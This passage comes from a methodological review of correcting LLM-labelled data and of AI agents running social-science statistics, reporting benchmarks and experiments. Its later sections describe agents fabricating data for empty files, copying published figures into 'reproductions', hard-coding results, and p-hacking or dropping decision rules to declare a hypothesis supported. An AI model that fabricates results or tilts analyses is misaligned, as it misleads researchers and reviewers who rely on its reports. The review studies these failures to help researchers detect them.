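The full method uses a better prediction than the raw label. The researcher fits a statistical model to the coded texts to estimate how likely a person is to say "yes", given the language model's label and the explanatory variables. In the example, this probability would be about 0.69 for a marked passage and 0.03 for an unmarked one. The researcher splits the texts into several groups and predicts the labels in each group using human labels from the others, so no text's own human label influences its prediction. Poor predictions widen the confidence interval, but they don't bias the estimate in a large sample.

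Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. For 17 of these, they estimated how common each category was, using labels from the open model Flan-UL2 and only 100 human labels per dataset. The typical errors, in percentage points, were as follows for four of the tasks:

| Task | Accuracy of the model's labels | Uncorrected | Human labels alone | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
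| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Where the model performed poorly, the corrected estimates were little better than those from the human labels alone. On emotion, the uncorrected estimates were closest to the true value on average, because the model's errors nearly cancelled out and the correction added noise. But the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time, compared with 94% for the corrected ones.

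### Why the sampling probabilities must be known

A random sample contains few cases of a rare category, so researchers often want people to code more of the texts that the model assigned to that category. They can do this if they record each text's probability of being chosen.

Suppose researchers code 250 of the 1,300 passages the model marked and 250 of the 3,700 it left unmarked, and find 77 false positives and 7 misses. Each coded passage from the marked group represents 5.2 passages, and each one from the unmarked group represents 14.8. With these weights, the average difference between the researchers' codes and the model's is −5.9 points, which lowers the estimate from 26% to 20.1%. An unweighted average would be −70/500, or −14 points, and would lower the estimate too far, to 12%.

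Every text must also have some chance of being selected. If people coded only marked passages, they would find the false positives but none of the misses, and the estimate would be 18%. If they chose passages for being short or easy to understand, nobody could say how many other passages each one represented.

Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend a validation sample balanced across categories, because it shows how well the model does on each one. The same sample can be used to correct the errors if the researcher records the probability of selecting each text. Fang and colleagues also advise keeping these texts separate from the ones used to develop the prompt. If the prompt is tuned on the validation sample, the model will probably make fewer errors there than on other texts,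 so the correction would be too small.

### Fewer false positives, more missed differences

A correction makes it harder to detect small differences. In the earlier example, the model's labels showed a false gap of 4 points between two groups with equal true shares. If people code 500 passages from each group, the correction removes this gap on average, but the standard error of the difference rises from 0.85 to 1.7 points. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 5 points. With the human labels alone, the difference would have to be about 7 points for the study to have the same chance of detecting it.

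Baumann and colleagues measured this trade-off on their 37 coding tasks. They tested 21 techniques, which differed in three ways:

- People coded texts chosen at random, texts on which the model was least confident, or texts on which another program predicted that the model was wrong.
- The analysis used only the human labels, replaced the model's labels with human ones where available, or applied a statistical correction.
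- The model was a random choice, GPT-4o, or the one that did best on the human-coded sample.

Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left the false positive rate between 30% and 38%, because most texts still had uncorrected labels. Design-based supervised learning lowered the rate substantially. Confidence-driven inference, which has people code more of the texts the model probably got wrong and then adjusts for this uneven sampling, brought it down to the expected 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with simple replacement.

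Using only the human labels often worked best. With 100 labels, the false positive rate was about 10%. With 1,000, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower than with any technique that used a language model. How the researchers chose the texts for coding made little difference. Picking the best model for each task lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

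These results depend partly on the standard of comparison, a regression on all the human labels, often thousands of them. Any method that relies on a few hundred human labels will miss many of the differences that are significant in that regression.

It is more surprising that the human labels alone beat the corrections, since a correction that gives the model's labels the best weight should never be less precise than the human labels. One possible reason is that the corrections had to estimate this weight from small samples. Corrections may also work better with newer models, because more accurate model labels make a correction more precise.

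### Newer models and label probabilities

In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested corrections with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. They asked each model for the probability of every category instead of a single label. A model might give one comment a 55% probability of being hate speech and another 98%. With single labels, both would be coded as hate speech, although people are more likely to disagree about the first.

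Wang and Li compared regression coefficients from each method with those from all the human labels. The table shows the typical error for Claude Sonnet 5, in percentage points, with 300 human labels for hate speech and 450 for protest events:

| | Hate speech | Protest events |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.23 | 5.19 |
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 5.51 | 3.47 |
| Prediction-powered style (w = 1), labels | 5.67 | 5.34 |
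| Prediction-powered style (w = 1), probabilities | 4.84 | 4.38 |
| Design-based style, labels | 4.81 | 4.26 |
| Design-based style, probabilities | 4.66 | 4.09 |

With ordinary labels, the design-based correction had a smaller error than the human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 7% to 18%. The unweighted correction did slightly worse than the human labels alone on both tasks in the table. These results support correcting current models' labels rather than discarding them, as long as the method estimates how much weight to give them. Wang and Li measured only the size of the errors, whereas Baumann and colleagues measured how often a study would reach the wrong conclusion.

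Probabilities made both corrections more precise in all nine combinations. They reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8% in the unweighted correction and by 0.6% to 4.1% in the design-based one, which already uses the human labels to estimate how informative each label is. Without correction, probabilities helped in only five of the nine.

On protest events, the uncorrected labels had the smallest error, so correcting them made the estimates worse on average. A researcher can't know this in advance, and with a small validation sample she can't easily tell whether the labels have little bias or the sample is too small to show it.

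### How many texts people need to code

Two benchmarks suggest that the methods need at least about 200 human labels to work properly. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two corrections on four datasets, with labels from three language models and an older text classifier. It started at 200 human labels because the methods became unstable below that. *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026) tested prediction-powered inference on two collections of videos. With 80 human labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 80% and 96% of the time, depending on the category. With 200, they contained it at least 95% of the time in every category.

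Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues found that both corrections gave estimates closer to the full human result than a small human sample alone did. Design-based supervised learning did better on average but was less consistent. On a misinformation dataset, it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and the human labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not explain why. Comparing results from both corrections is therefore a sensible check, and a researcher can decide in advance which one to report.

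*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends coding 5% to 10% of the texts. But precision depends mainly on the number of coded texts, not their share. Five percent is 50 texts in a collection of 1,000 but 2,500 in a collection of 50,000.

Two hundred human-coded texts may give a valid interval that is still too wide to answer the question. Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that, when the collection is large, the model reduces the number of human labels needed by about R², the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones. In the example with 20% true cases, R² is 0.53, so the model roughly halves the number of labels needed. If only 2% of passages were true cases, the same model would have an R² of 0.12 and reduce the number by only about 12%. A random sample of 200 would then contain about four true cases, too few to show how often the model misses them.

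Comparisons between groups require more coding, because each group has its own errors. In the example with two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3 points, people would have to code about 1,500 passages per group (3,000 in total) with the correction, compared with 2,800 per group without the model.

Combining several models can also improve precision. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* found on three datasets that design-based corrections restored valid estimates but made them less precise, and that combining several models with downloadable weights recovered much of the lost precision.

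Researchers with several coding tasks can also assign more human labels to the tasks where the model is less informative. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, tested a method that learns which tasks these are during coding. In a survey with 68 questions, it reduced the number of human labels needed for the same accuracy by at most 4.5% compared with an equal split, so an equal split is usually good enough.

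### When the label is an explanatory variable

The 2023 version of design-based supervised learning corrects a label only when the label is the outcome of the regression. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, propose a method for labels and scores used as explanatory variables. Their method requires no human coding.

Their method relies on having two measures of the same thing with independent errors. Suppose a study relates household income to how religious a parent's answers are, on a numerical scale. As with yes/no labels, random error in the scores shrinks the estimated effect. If the error variance is half the true variance, the estimate is only 1/1.5, or 67%, of the true effect. But independent errors don't affect the covariance between two measures, so the researcher can recover the effect with

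effect = covariance(income, second measure) / covariance(first measure, second measure)

The second measure is called an instrument for the first. Canen and Enamorado obtain it by splitting the dataset at random and measuring the concept separately in each part. They reanalysed a study of the German parliament, which had found that speeches with language more typical of women received fewer reactions from other members. In their reanalysis, the effect was 50% to 100% larger for most outcomes. The effect also grew in a second study, which had found that Chinese firms facing more political risk spent more on poverty relief.

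The method removes only errors that are independent between the two measures. A model that misreads a dialect will probably do so in both parts of the data, and the instrument then contains the same bias. The method also suits numerical scores better than yes/no labels. Errors in yes/no labels depend on the true value, because a true case can only be missed and a non-case can only be wrongly marked. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the formula would give an estimate of the effect about 18% too large even if the errors were otherwise independent. Researchers who can afford a validation sample should therefore still collect one.

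### When the human labels are uncertain

A correction moves the estimate towards the one human labels would have produced, including the effect of any mistakes in those labels. Many projects have two people code each text and an expert settle some of the difficult cases. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, first use these expert decisions to correct the ordinary human labels, then use the corrected labels to correct the model's.

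The expert must review a random sample of texts, with a known probability of selecting each text. She can review most of the texts where the coders disagreed, but must also review some where they agreed, because both coders may have made the same mistake. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, this two-step method had errors 10% to 17% smaller than a correction that used only the expert's labels.

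An expert's decision doesn't help if a text has two defensible readings. Nakamura and colleagues therefore developed bounds, which give a range of estimates instead of assuming one true label for every text. They use disagreement between language models as a sign that a text is ambiguous. In a simple version, if all the models mark 15% of passages as fitting a category and disagree on another 10%, the share that fits lies between 15% and 25%.

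Bounds for a difference between groups are wider than the bounds for either group. If the range is 15% to 25% for refugees and 10% to 18% for hosts, the difference could be anywhere from −3 to 15 points. The researcher could not tell which group voices more religious aspirations, however many passages the model labels. A range based on disagreement between models can also be too narrow, because the models may give the same wrong label.

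### Problems that no correction repairs

If the validation sample comes from different texts than the rest of the study, the correction may have the wrong size or direction. For example, a team might code only interviews held in Bengali because these are easier to check, although the model makes more mistakes on those translated from Rohingya. Ye, Lyu and Tao warn that this mismatch can bias the result unless the researcher reweights the sample. Changing the model or the prompt after estimating the correction causes a similar problem, because the new labels have different errors. The researcher can still use the human labels, but has to compare them with the new labels and calculate the correction again.

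A correction also can't remove a bias that the human coders share with the model. Suppose the true share of angry messages is 20% among speakers of a dialect, the model reports 26%, and the human coders, who also tend to read the dialect as angry, report 24%. The corrected estimate will be about 24%, and a larger validation sample will make it more precise but no closer to 20%. The two-step method of Chew and Williams helps only if the expert doesn't have the same bias. It may be more useful to have people who speak the dialect code the sample or help write the codebook.

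Finally, a correction can't make up for a poorly defined concept. Fang and colleagues point out that language models do not resolve conceptual ambiguity and may amplify it. If a codebook counts every mention of the Quran as a religious aspiration, people and models can both apply it perfectly, and the validation sample will show no errors. But the study will have measured how often parents mention the Quran, not what they hope for their children.

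## Are the numbers right when an AI agent runs the statistics?

Even with accurate labels, someone still has to merge them with the survey records, exclude cases that don't belong in the comparison, run the regression and copy the results into a table. When an agent does this work, the code it writes becomes another source of measurement error, even if the researcher asks a neutral question and has no preferred answer.

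A failure is easy to notice when the program stops with an error message or returns no result. A silent failure, such as counting the code for a missing answer as a real answer, is harder to notice and can affect one group more than another. Suppose a survey records life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and uses 99 for a missing answer, and the true average is 5 among both hosts and refugees. If 2% of the hosts' answers and 4% of the refugees' are missing, a program that treats 99 as a real score reports averages of 6.9 for hosts and 8.8 for refugees, a false gap of almost two points.

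### Agents fix loud failures more often than silent ones

In an August 2026 paper, Galiani and colleagues gave six models 40 statistical tasks in Stata, R and Python, the three languages social scientists use most. The models worked either as chatbots, which only wrote the program, or as agents, which could also run it, revise it and decide when to stop. Chatbots succeeded on 84% of the tasks and agents on 97%, but agents cost 3.4 times as much per run. Most of the gain came from letting the chatbot revise its program. In another version of the paper, Galiani and colleagues name only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna and report a rise in the success rate from 79% to 97%.

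Agents had almost none of the chatbots' loud failures but still had about half of the silent ones, so most of the remaining failures were silent. These figures imply that chatbots failed silently on roughly 3% to 6% of tasks, and agents on roughly 1.5% to 3%. Those rates are low for a single task, but a study involves many. If an analysis has 20 steps, each with an independent 2% chance of a silent error, the chance of at least one silent error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%.

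An AI agent is more likely to notice a failure that produces an error message than one that produces a wrong average, which looks like any other number. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measured this difference by tampering with the tools that agents used. Agents noticed a problem in 91.3% of the trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of those with a wrong value that looked plausible. Even the 58.8% overstates how well agents detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly.

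### Rerunning published studies

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, a test built from 54 published papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The agents received each paper's data and original program, but not the paper itself or anything that identified it. They had to answer 221 questions about the results, such as the size of a coefficient or which bar in a chart was highest.

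Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the questions correctly, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1%. Claude Code got every question right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. Much of the gap came from how the agents handled missing software packages and file paths that worked only on the original researcher's computer. Claude Code fixed all of these problems, while Codex gave up on 17.8% of the questions, even though its prompt included extra guidance on such fixes.

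Codex also gave a wrong answer to about 20% of the questions. Claude Code got 6.6% of the questions wrong, and all of these errors were silent because it always gave an answer. Some of them may have been misread charts rather than wrong calculations, since 93 of the questions were about plots.

These rates are for an easy version of the task, because Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that matched the published ones in three manual runs, and the original researchers had already chosen the variables and methods. On 28 social science packages from an older benchmark, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when they could see the papers' titles and authors, but 88.9% and 76.5% respectively when they could not. A researcher who tests an agent on a well-known study may therefore partly be testing whether it can find or recall the published answer.

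### Questions that the data cannot answer

Ten of the 221 questions had no answer in the files. For example, one paper studied cheating on surveys in Germany and the United States, but its public files contained only the German data. The correct answer to a question about the share of American respondents who cheated was therefore "No Data". These questions test for fabrication, because any number an agent gives can't have come from the data.

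Both agents correctly answered "No Data" every time when they had only the files. Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the test with the published article, which contained the missing numbers. In a third version, they gave the agents the article and a confirmatory prompt with instructions to explore alternative defensible approaches and select the results closest to the published ones.

| Correct answers | Files only | Files and article | Files, article and confirmatory prompt |
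|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all questions | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Codex, all questions | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Claude Code, missing data | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex, missing data | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

Access to the article made both agents slightly more accurate overall, but it also led them to answer some of the impossible questions by copying the published number. A journal that used such an agent to check a study could receive a report that the result had been reproduced, even though nobody had the data to reproduce it.

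Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the fabrication in the third version to the confirmatory prompt. Their figures support this for Codex but not for Claude Code, which made up answers slightly more often when given only the article. Each percentage for missing data is based on only 30 answers, from three runs of the same ten questions.

The confirmatory prompt also cut the share of questions Codex failed to answer, from 12.2% with the article alone to 0.5%. Most of the additional answers were right, but wrong answers also rose, from about 22% of all questions to 25%. Pushing an agent to finish can therefore replace some missing answers with wrong ones, which are harder to notice.

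### Empty files and invented data

Agents did much worse in *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026), where missing data made the whole task impossible. In three of its 33 scenarios, the data file was empty. All seven models, including GPT 5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, generated synthetic data in all three and wrote a report based on it. They differed only in whether they disclosed that the data were synthetic.

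In one case, the file that was supposed to contain sensor readings from factory machines had only a row of column names. Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that did not exist.

The original prompt pressed the models to complete the task. When Yang and colleagues removed this pressure, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models generated synthetic data just as often. In ordinary use, then, an agent's output may well include a note that the data are simulated, perhaps in a code comment or near the end of the report, where a researcher who copies only the results table would miss it.

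The agents' perfect score on the missing-data questions in SocSci-Repro-Bench seems to contradict this result, possibly because those questions offered "No Data" as an answer. An agent could therefore report the problem and still complete the task. The models in SciIntegrity-Bench could also stop and explain why, but then they would not deliver the report they had been asked for. Giving the agent an explicit way to record missing data is therefore a simple precaution.

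Other documented cases began with a smaller obstacle:

- In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent running MiniMax-M3 was combining published experiments in a meta-analysis. It could not read one paper's tables because they were images, so it made up group averages from the paper's verbal descriptions and calculated effect sizes and confidence intervals from them. A comment in its program called this step a reconstruction.
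- *PRBench* (2026) describes agents reproducing physics papers whose simulations crashed or ran too slowly. Instead of finding the cause, some agents filled the output files with values typed into the program or taken from a hand-fitted curve.
- *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports that, after failed downloads of climate data, agents filled the variables with random numbers. Its developers now block any program that does this, and require a tool that cannot reach its source to report the failure and name what is missing.

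It is unclear how often this happens. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* found that invented results were rare. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a much higher rate from MLR-Bench, a 2025 test of machine learning research, in which programming agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. The two findings aren't directly comparable, because the 80% includes invalid results, which can come from honest mistakes. All of these tests covered fields other than social science or deliberately made honest completion impossible, so none gives a rate for routine survey analysis.

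### Rebuilding a study from its written methods

Researchers who start a new analysis have no existing program to rerun. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, April 2026) came closer to this situation, using 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced successfully. One language model extracted a description of the methods from each paper, and another blanked out the numbers in its tables. An agent then had to write a new program to fill in the tables, using the description and the original data. In preliminary versions, agents that could see the published results had often just copied them.

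Across seven combinations of model and agent software, 78% to 91% of the reproduced coefficients had the same sign as the originals. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68%. In the best combination, GPT-5.4 running in the open-source program OpenCode, 43% of the coefficients were within 2% of the original value and more than 80% fell inside the original 95% confidence interval. These figures exclude coefficients that the agents failed to produce, which averaged 18% of the total.

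Kohler and colleagues had another agent compare the new programs with the original ones to find the causes of the mismatches. The most common cause was that the paper left out a detail or described something different from what the original program did. The agents' mistakes were the second most common. Other mismatches came from missing data or errors in the extracted description. An AI agent made these attributions, so the ranking is less certain than the mismatches themselves.

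In one paper, the data recorded political parties as numbers, but the paper's text did not say which number meant Democrats. Claude Code assumed 100, and OpenCode with GPT-5.4 assumed the correct number, 200. Both programs ran without an error message. A careful research assistant would have looked for documentation or asked. A researcher can prevent this kind of error by giving the agent the survey's codebook, with the meaning of every value.

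### New data for an old study

Political scientist Andy Hall tried the method on his own work and described the results to Grossmann (2026) in *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*. Hall's study found that sending every voter a postal ballot had little effect on the Democrats' share of the vote. He had Claude Code reproduce that result and extend it with newer elections. Another researcher independently did the extension by hand.

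Claude Code reproduced the old results exactly, but its new dataset left out some elections for governor and the Senate that the instructions had asked for. It was also off by a year on when one of 30 California counties adopted the policy. The researcher checking its work had at first made the same mistake, because the official website was confusing. None of these errors changed the estimate much.

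Claude Code also failed to mention that a new state law had introduced a similar policy across California after 2020, so the original distinction between counties no longer meant quite the same thing. Hall thought most human research assistants would also have missed this. Checking the agent's numbers against its instructions would not reveal the problem, because Claude Code had followed the definition it was given.

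### Teams with and without ChatGPT

The best comparison with people comes from Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce results from a published study, look for errors in its program and data, and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. Members of AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article, program or data themselves and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

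| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The experiment ran from February to November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% is weak evidence about current agents. ChatGPT at that time also could not work through a folder of files on the researcher's computer, which Claude Code and Codex can do.

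The result for AI-assisted teams may be less outdated, because it also depends on how people behave when they have help. These teams reproduced the results about as often as teams without AI, but found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect the study's claims. They may have read less of the original program themselves, but the experiment did not establish the reason. Newer models might find more errors on their own, but a researcher who relies on one should not assume she is checking as carefully as she would without it.

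### Tests from late 2026

Newer systems divide the work among several agents. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, used separate agents to list the possible analyses for a published paper, judge which ones were valid, run them and review the program. No one could read the results until the review was complete. The system reproduced the original estimates of all ten papers it was tested on, for tens of dollars per paper, though ten successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. The agents also found the substantive errors in one another's work before the human reviewers did.

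Checking on this scale takes a lot of computing. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a system running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 that used a median of about 88 agents per paper. In a sample of runs, the median run took 22 hours.

Agents can also disagree without any of them making an error. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude Code agents independently analyse the same stock market data. In the agents' estimates of how trading volume had changed, 95% of the variation came from whether they measured volume in dollars or in shares. Both measures are legitimate, so the researcher has to decide which one the study is about before checking whether the number is right.

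### Which checks find silent errors

Rerunning the finished program from the raw files in an empty folder shows whether it produces the numbers in the report. This catches a coefficient that the agent copied from an article or wrote from memory, but not a mistake in the program, which will return the same wrong value each time, or invented data typed into the program. Kohler and colleagues therefore also searched the programs for results entered as plain numbers instead of calculated from the data.

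Asking the agent to start from scratch is more informative. When Kohler and colleagues did this for 20 papers, most tables were about as accurate as before, but around half of the coefficients differed significantly between runs. Such differences point to steps the instructions left open. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because an agent may repeat its mistake. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), Claude and GPT-5 each tried to fix each software bug five times. On 26 tasks they submitted a fix every time and all five were wrong, and the wrong fixes resembled one another much more than fixes for unrelated bugs did.

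A stronger check is to write a second program independently, preferably in another language. Cunningham gives an example in *Claude Code 24* of an error this would expose. In Stata, the command "replace x = 10 if x > 10" also changes missing values to 10, because Stata treats a missing value as larger than any number. The equivalent commands in R and Python leave missing values unchanged, so the results would differ.

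Cunningham argues that if errors in the three languages are independent, the chance of the same error in all of them is the product of their error rates. With a 5% error rate in each, this would be 1 in 8,000. But an agent that misunderstands the data, for example by wrongly taking party 100 to mean Democrats, will repeat the mistake in all three programs. If such misunderstandings affect 2% of analyses, at least 2% will be wrong in all three languages, however rare other errors are. Using a different model for the second program helps somewhat, as long as neither agent can see the other's work. In trial runs for Gao and Xiao's pilot, agents that were not isolated found and copied other agents' results. Comparing programs also works best for calculations that always give the same answer, since methods that draw random samples will give slightly different results anyway.

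Researchers can also test the program on data where they already know the right answer. They could, for example, simulate a large survey in which refugees score exactly 5 points higher than hosts on average, using the same variable names as the real survey. If the program reports a gap of 12 points, something is wrong. The simulated survey needs to include the awkward features of the real one, such as missing answers coded as 99, or the program will pass the test and still fail on the real data.

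Testing an AI tool on data with a known answer can also reveal wrong conclusions drawn from correct arithmetic. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave an AI tool data on 100 simulated people. The tool reported that more educated people took part in fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019), and suggested that flexible schedules might explain a slight rise among people with postgraduate degrees. An analysis that looks for the strongest of many correlations will often find a significant one by chance. With 20 independent tests of unrelated variables, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%.

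None of these checks replaces reading the code that prepares the data. The known errors in the published studies that Brodeur and colleagues used included wrongly defined variables, faulty merges and uncleaned data. Claude Code's mistakes in Hall's study were also in the dataset rather than the regression. The researcher can ask the agent to print the number of rows before and after every merge and exclusion, the range of each variable, and the number of missing values in each group, then compare these with the survey's documentation. A maximum of 99 on a 10-point scale is easy to see in this printout. A count of elections by year and office would have shown which ones were missing from Hall's data.

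## Do AI agents bend an analysis towards the result the researcher wants?

Agents can run statistics correctly and still mislead if their input reveals which answer the researcher wants. This could happen at three points in the immigration study. The agent chooses which specifications to try, such as which countries to include and whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country (the stock) or the number arriving (the flow). It then chooses which estimates to report. P-hacking affects only these first two choices. Finally, the agent decides whether the reported estimates support the hypothesis.

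### Pressure on published null results

Asher, Malzahn, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents for p-hacking in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex the data from four published political science studies that used different research designs and had found little or no effect. They framed the research in two ways and applied four levels of pressure to find a significant result. They ran 640 sessions, about ten for each combination of model, study, framing and pressure level.

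Both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts and refused direct requests for significant results, treating these as scientific misconduct. But according to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure*, they searched systematically through specifications when a request described the task in more acceptable terms. An agent that refuses a blunt request may therefore still p-hack when the request sounds legitimate.

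The estimates grew most in the studies whose designs left the most choices open. In a randomised experiment, a simple comparison of two groups is enough to estimate the effect, and adding control variables rarely changes the estimate much. In an observational study, the estimate can depend heavily on the choice of controls, sample and years, so trying different combinations is more likely to produce a favourable result. This may also explain why a request for favourable results did not lower accuracy on the reproduction tasks of Alizadeh and colleagues, where the original program had already fixed these choices.

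### The same estimates with a different verdict

In their immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues measured estimates and verdicts separately. They ran each agent 20 times with each of three prompts. The first was neutral. In the second, they told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and favoured tougher immigration laws. In the third, they told it to look for defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

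| Runs that declared the hypothesis supported, out of 20 | Neutral | Stated belief | Told to seek support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The stated belief changed the agents' methods. Claude Code included more countries, while Codex more often added controls for stable differences between countries and between years. But the average estimate hardly changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. The small increases in supportive verdicts could easily be due to chance, although 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

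The instruction to seek support for the hypothesis raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts that were supportive from 10% to 90%. The share of its estimates that were negative and significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be chance. In a typical run, most estimates still did not support the hypothesis, even though the conclusion did.

The instruction had much less effect on Codex. Its share of significant negative estimates barely changed, from 23.4% to 24.7%. Its share of significant positive estimates, which contradict the hypothesis, fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's specifications, but a slight bias towards the hypothesis would also reduce contrary results.

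### How the decision rule disappeared

Claude Code mostly reached its new verdicts by omitting the decision rule or not applying it. The number of plans that stated a rule fell from 11 with the neutral prompt (the paper reports 12 in one place) to eight with the instruction to seek support. The number with a demanding rule, which requires a set number of significant survey items, fell from six to two, and the number of conclusions that quoted the plan's rule fell from ten to two.

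Among runs with no rule in the plan, at least ten of the 12 given the instruction declared support, compared with two of the nine given the neutral prompt. But these counts imply that having a rule gave little protection. Among runs with a rule, at least six of the eight given the instruction declared support, compared with none of the 11 given the neutral prompt.

The agent loosened its criterion in only three runs. In the first, it decided afterwards to count how many of 18 effects were in the predicted direction, whether or not they were significant. In the second, it had two possible criteria and chose the more lenient one, although its main specification called for the other. In the third, it relaxed the threshold to include a p-value of 0.10.

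Codex wrote rules into its plans slightly more often with the instruction (three plans) than without it (none). It also used lenient rules in five runs instead of one, accepting a significant effect of either the stock or the flow of immigrants.

### Beliefs in people and in agents

In the same study, human researchers' beliefs were related to their estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the 24 teams most opposed to immigration with 24 teams in the middle. The average estimate was −0.013 in the first group and −0.001 in the second, but two teams in each group declared the hypothesis supported, so the groups' verdicts did not differ. Claude Code showed the opposite pattern when instructed to seek support, though the comparison is uneven because the human teams received no such instruction.

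Older agents behaved like people with strong views. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short paragraph stating a pro- or anti-immigration belief and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried ten specifications in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 to report. The gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between pro- and anti-immigration researchers in the human study. Some of the agents' gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship.

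According to the agents' logs, both groups got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap between them widened as they used each round's results to decide what to try next, and again when they selected the final specification. Two agents found similar small negative effects. The anti-immigration agent treated them as evidence for the hypothesis, while the pro-immigration agent attributed them to other differences between countries and added controls.

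The effect of a stated belief may already be disappearing. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated the immigration test in *Inference After Coding Agents*, using the same prompts and a corrected version of the data. They found the same pattern with Sonnet 4.6, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent assigned a pro- or anti-immigration belief reported a significant result that matched it. Alizadeh and colleagues may have found no effect because they used newer models, or because their agents didn't have to pick a single result from 100.

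### Asking for a compelling finding

Models that ignore a stated political belief may still favour significant results. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two follow-ups. The programme had no effect on anything. The prompt said that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" for its next study and also asked the agent to discuss how exploratory the finding was. The agents reported a significant result in most of the trials:

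| Model | Trials with a significant result |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

This request does not sound like a call for misconduct. With 18 independent outcomes, at least one would be significant by chance in 60% of the trials. To reach 98%, an agent must also search in other ways, such as by trying different subgroups or sets of controls.

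The individual analyses were mostly sound. In a related simulation, the researchers ran the agents' finished programs on new data that contained no effects, and the results were significant 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about as often as they should be. The p-values were misleading only because the agents had used the same data to choose the analysis and to test it. Some agents corrected for the number of tests, but this did not solve the problem because they had also chosen which tests to count after looking at the data.

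A researcher can't infer from one sound analysis that the next will be sound too, because the same model can behave differently on another dataset. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the most statistically compelling result from a famous study of minimum wages, it declined to lead with that result because, it said, picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data would overstate the evidence. Repeated runs showed no sign that it was selecting for significance. But in simulated trials with no real effect, the same model found a significant one three quarters of the time.

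### Harsh and hopeful write-ups

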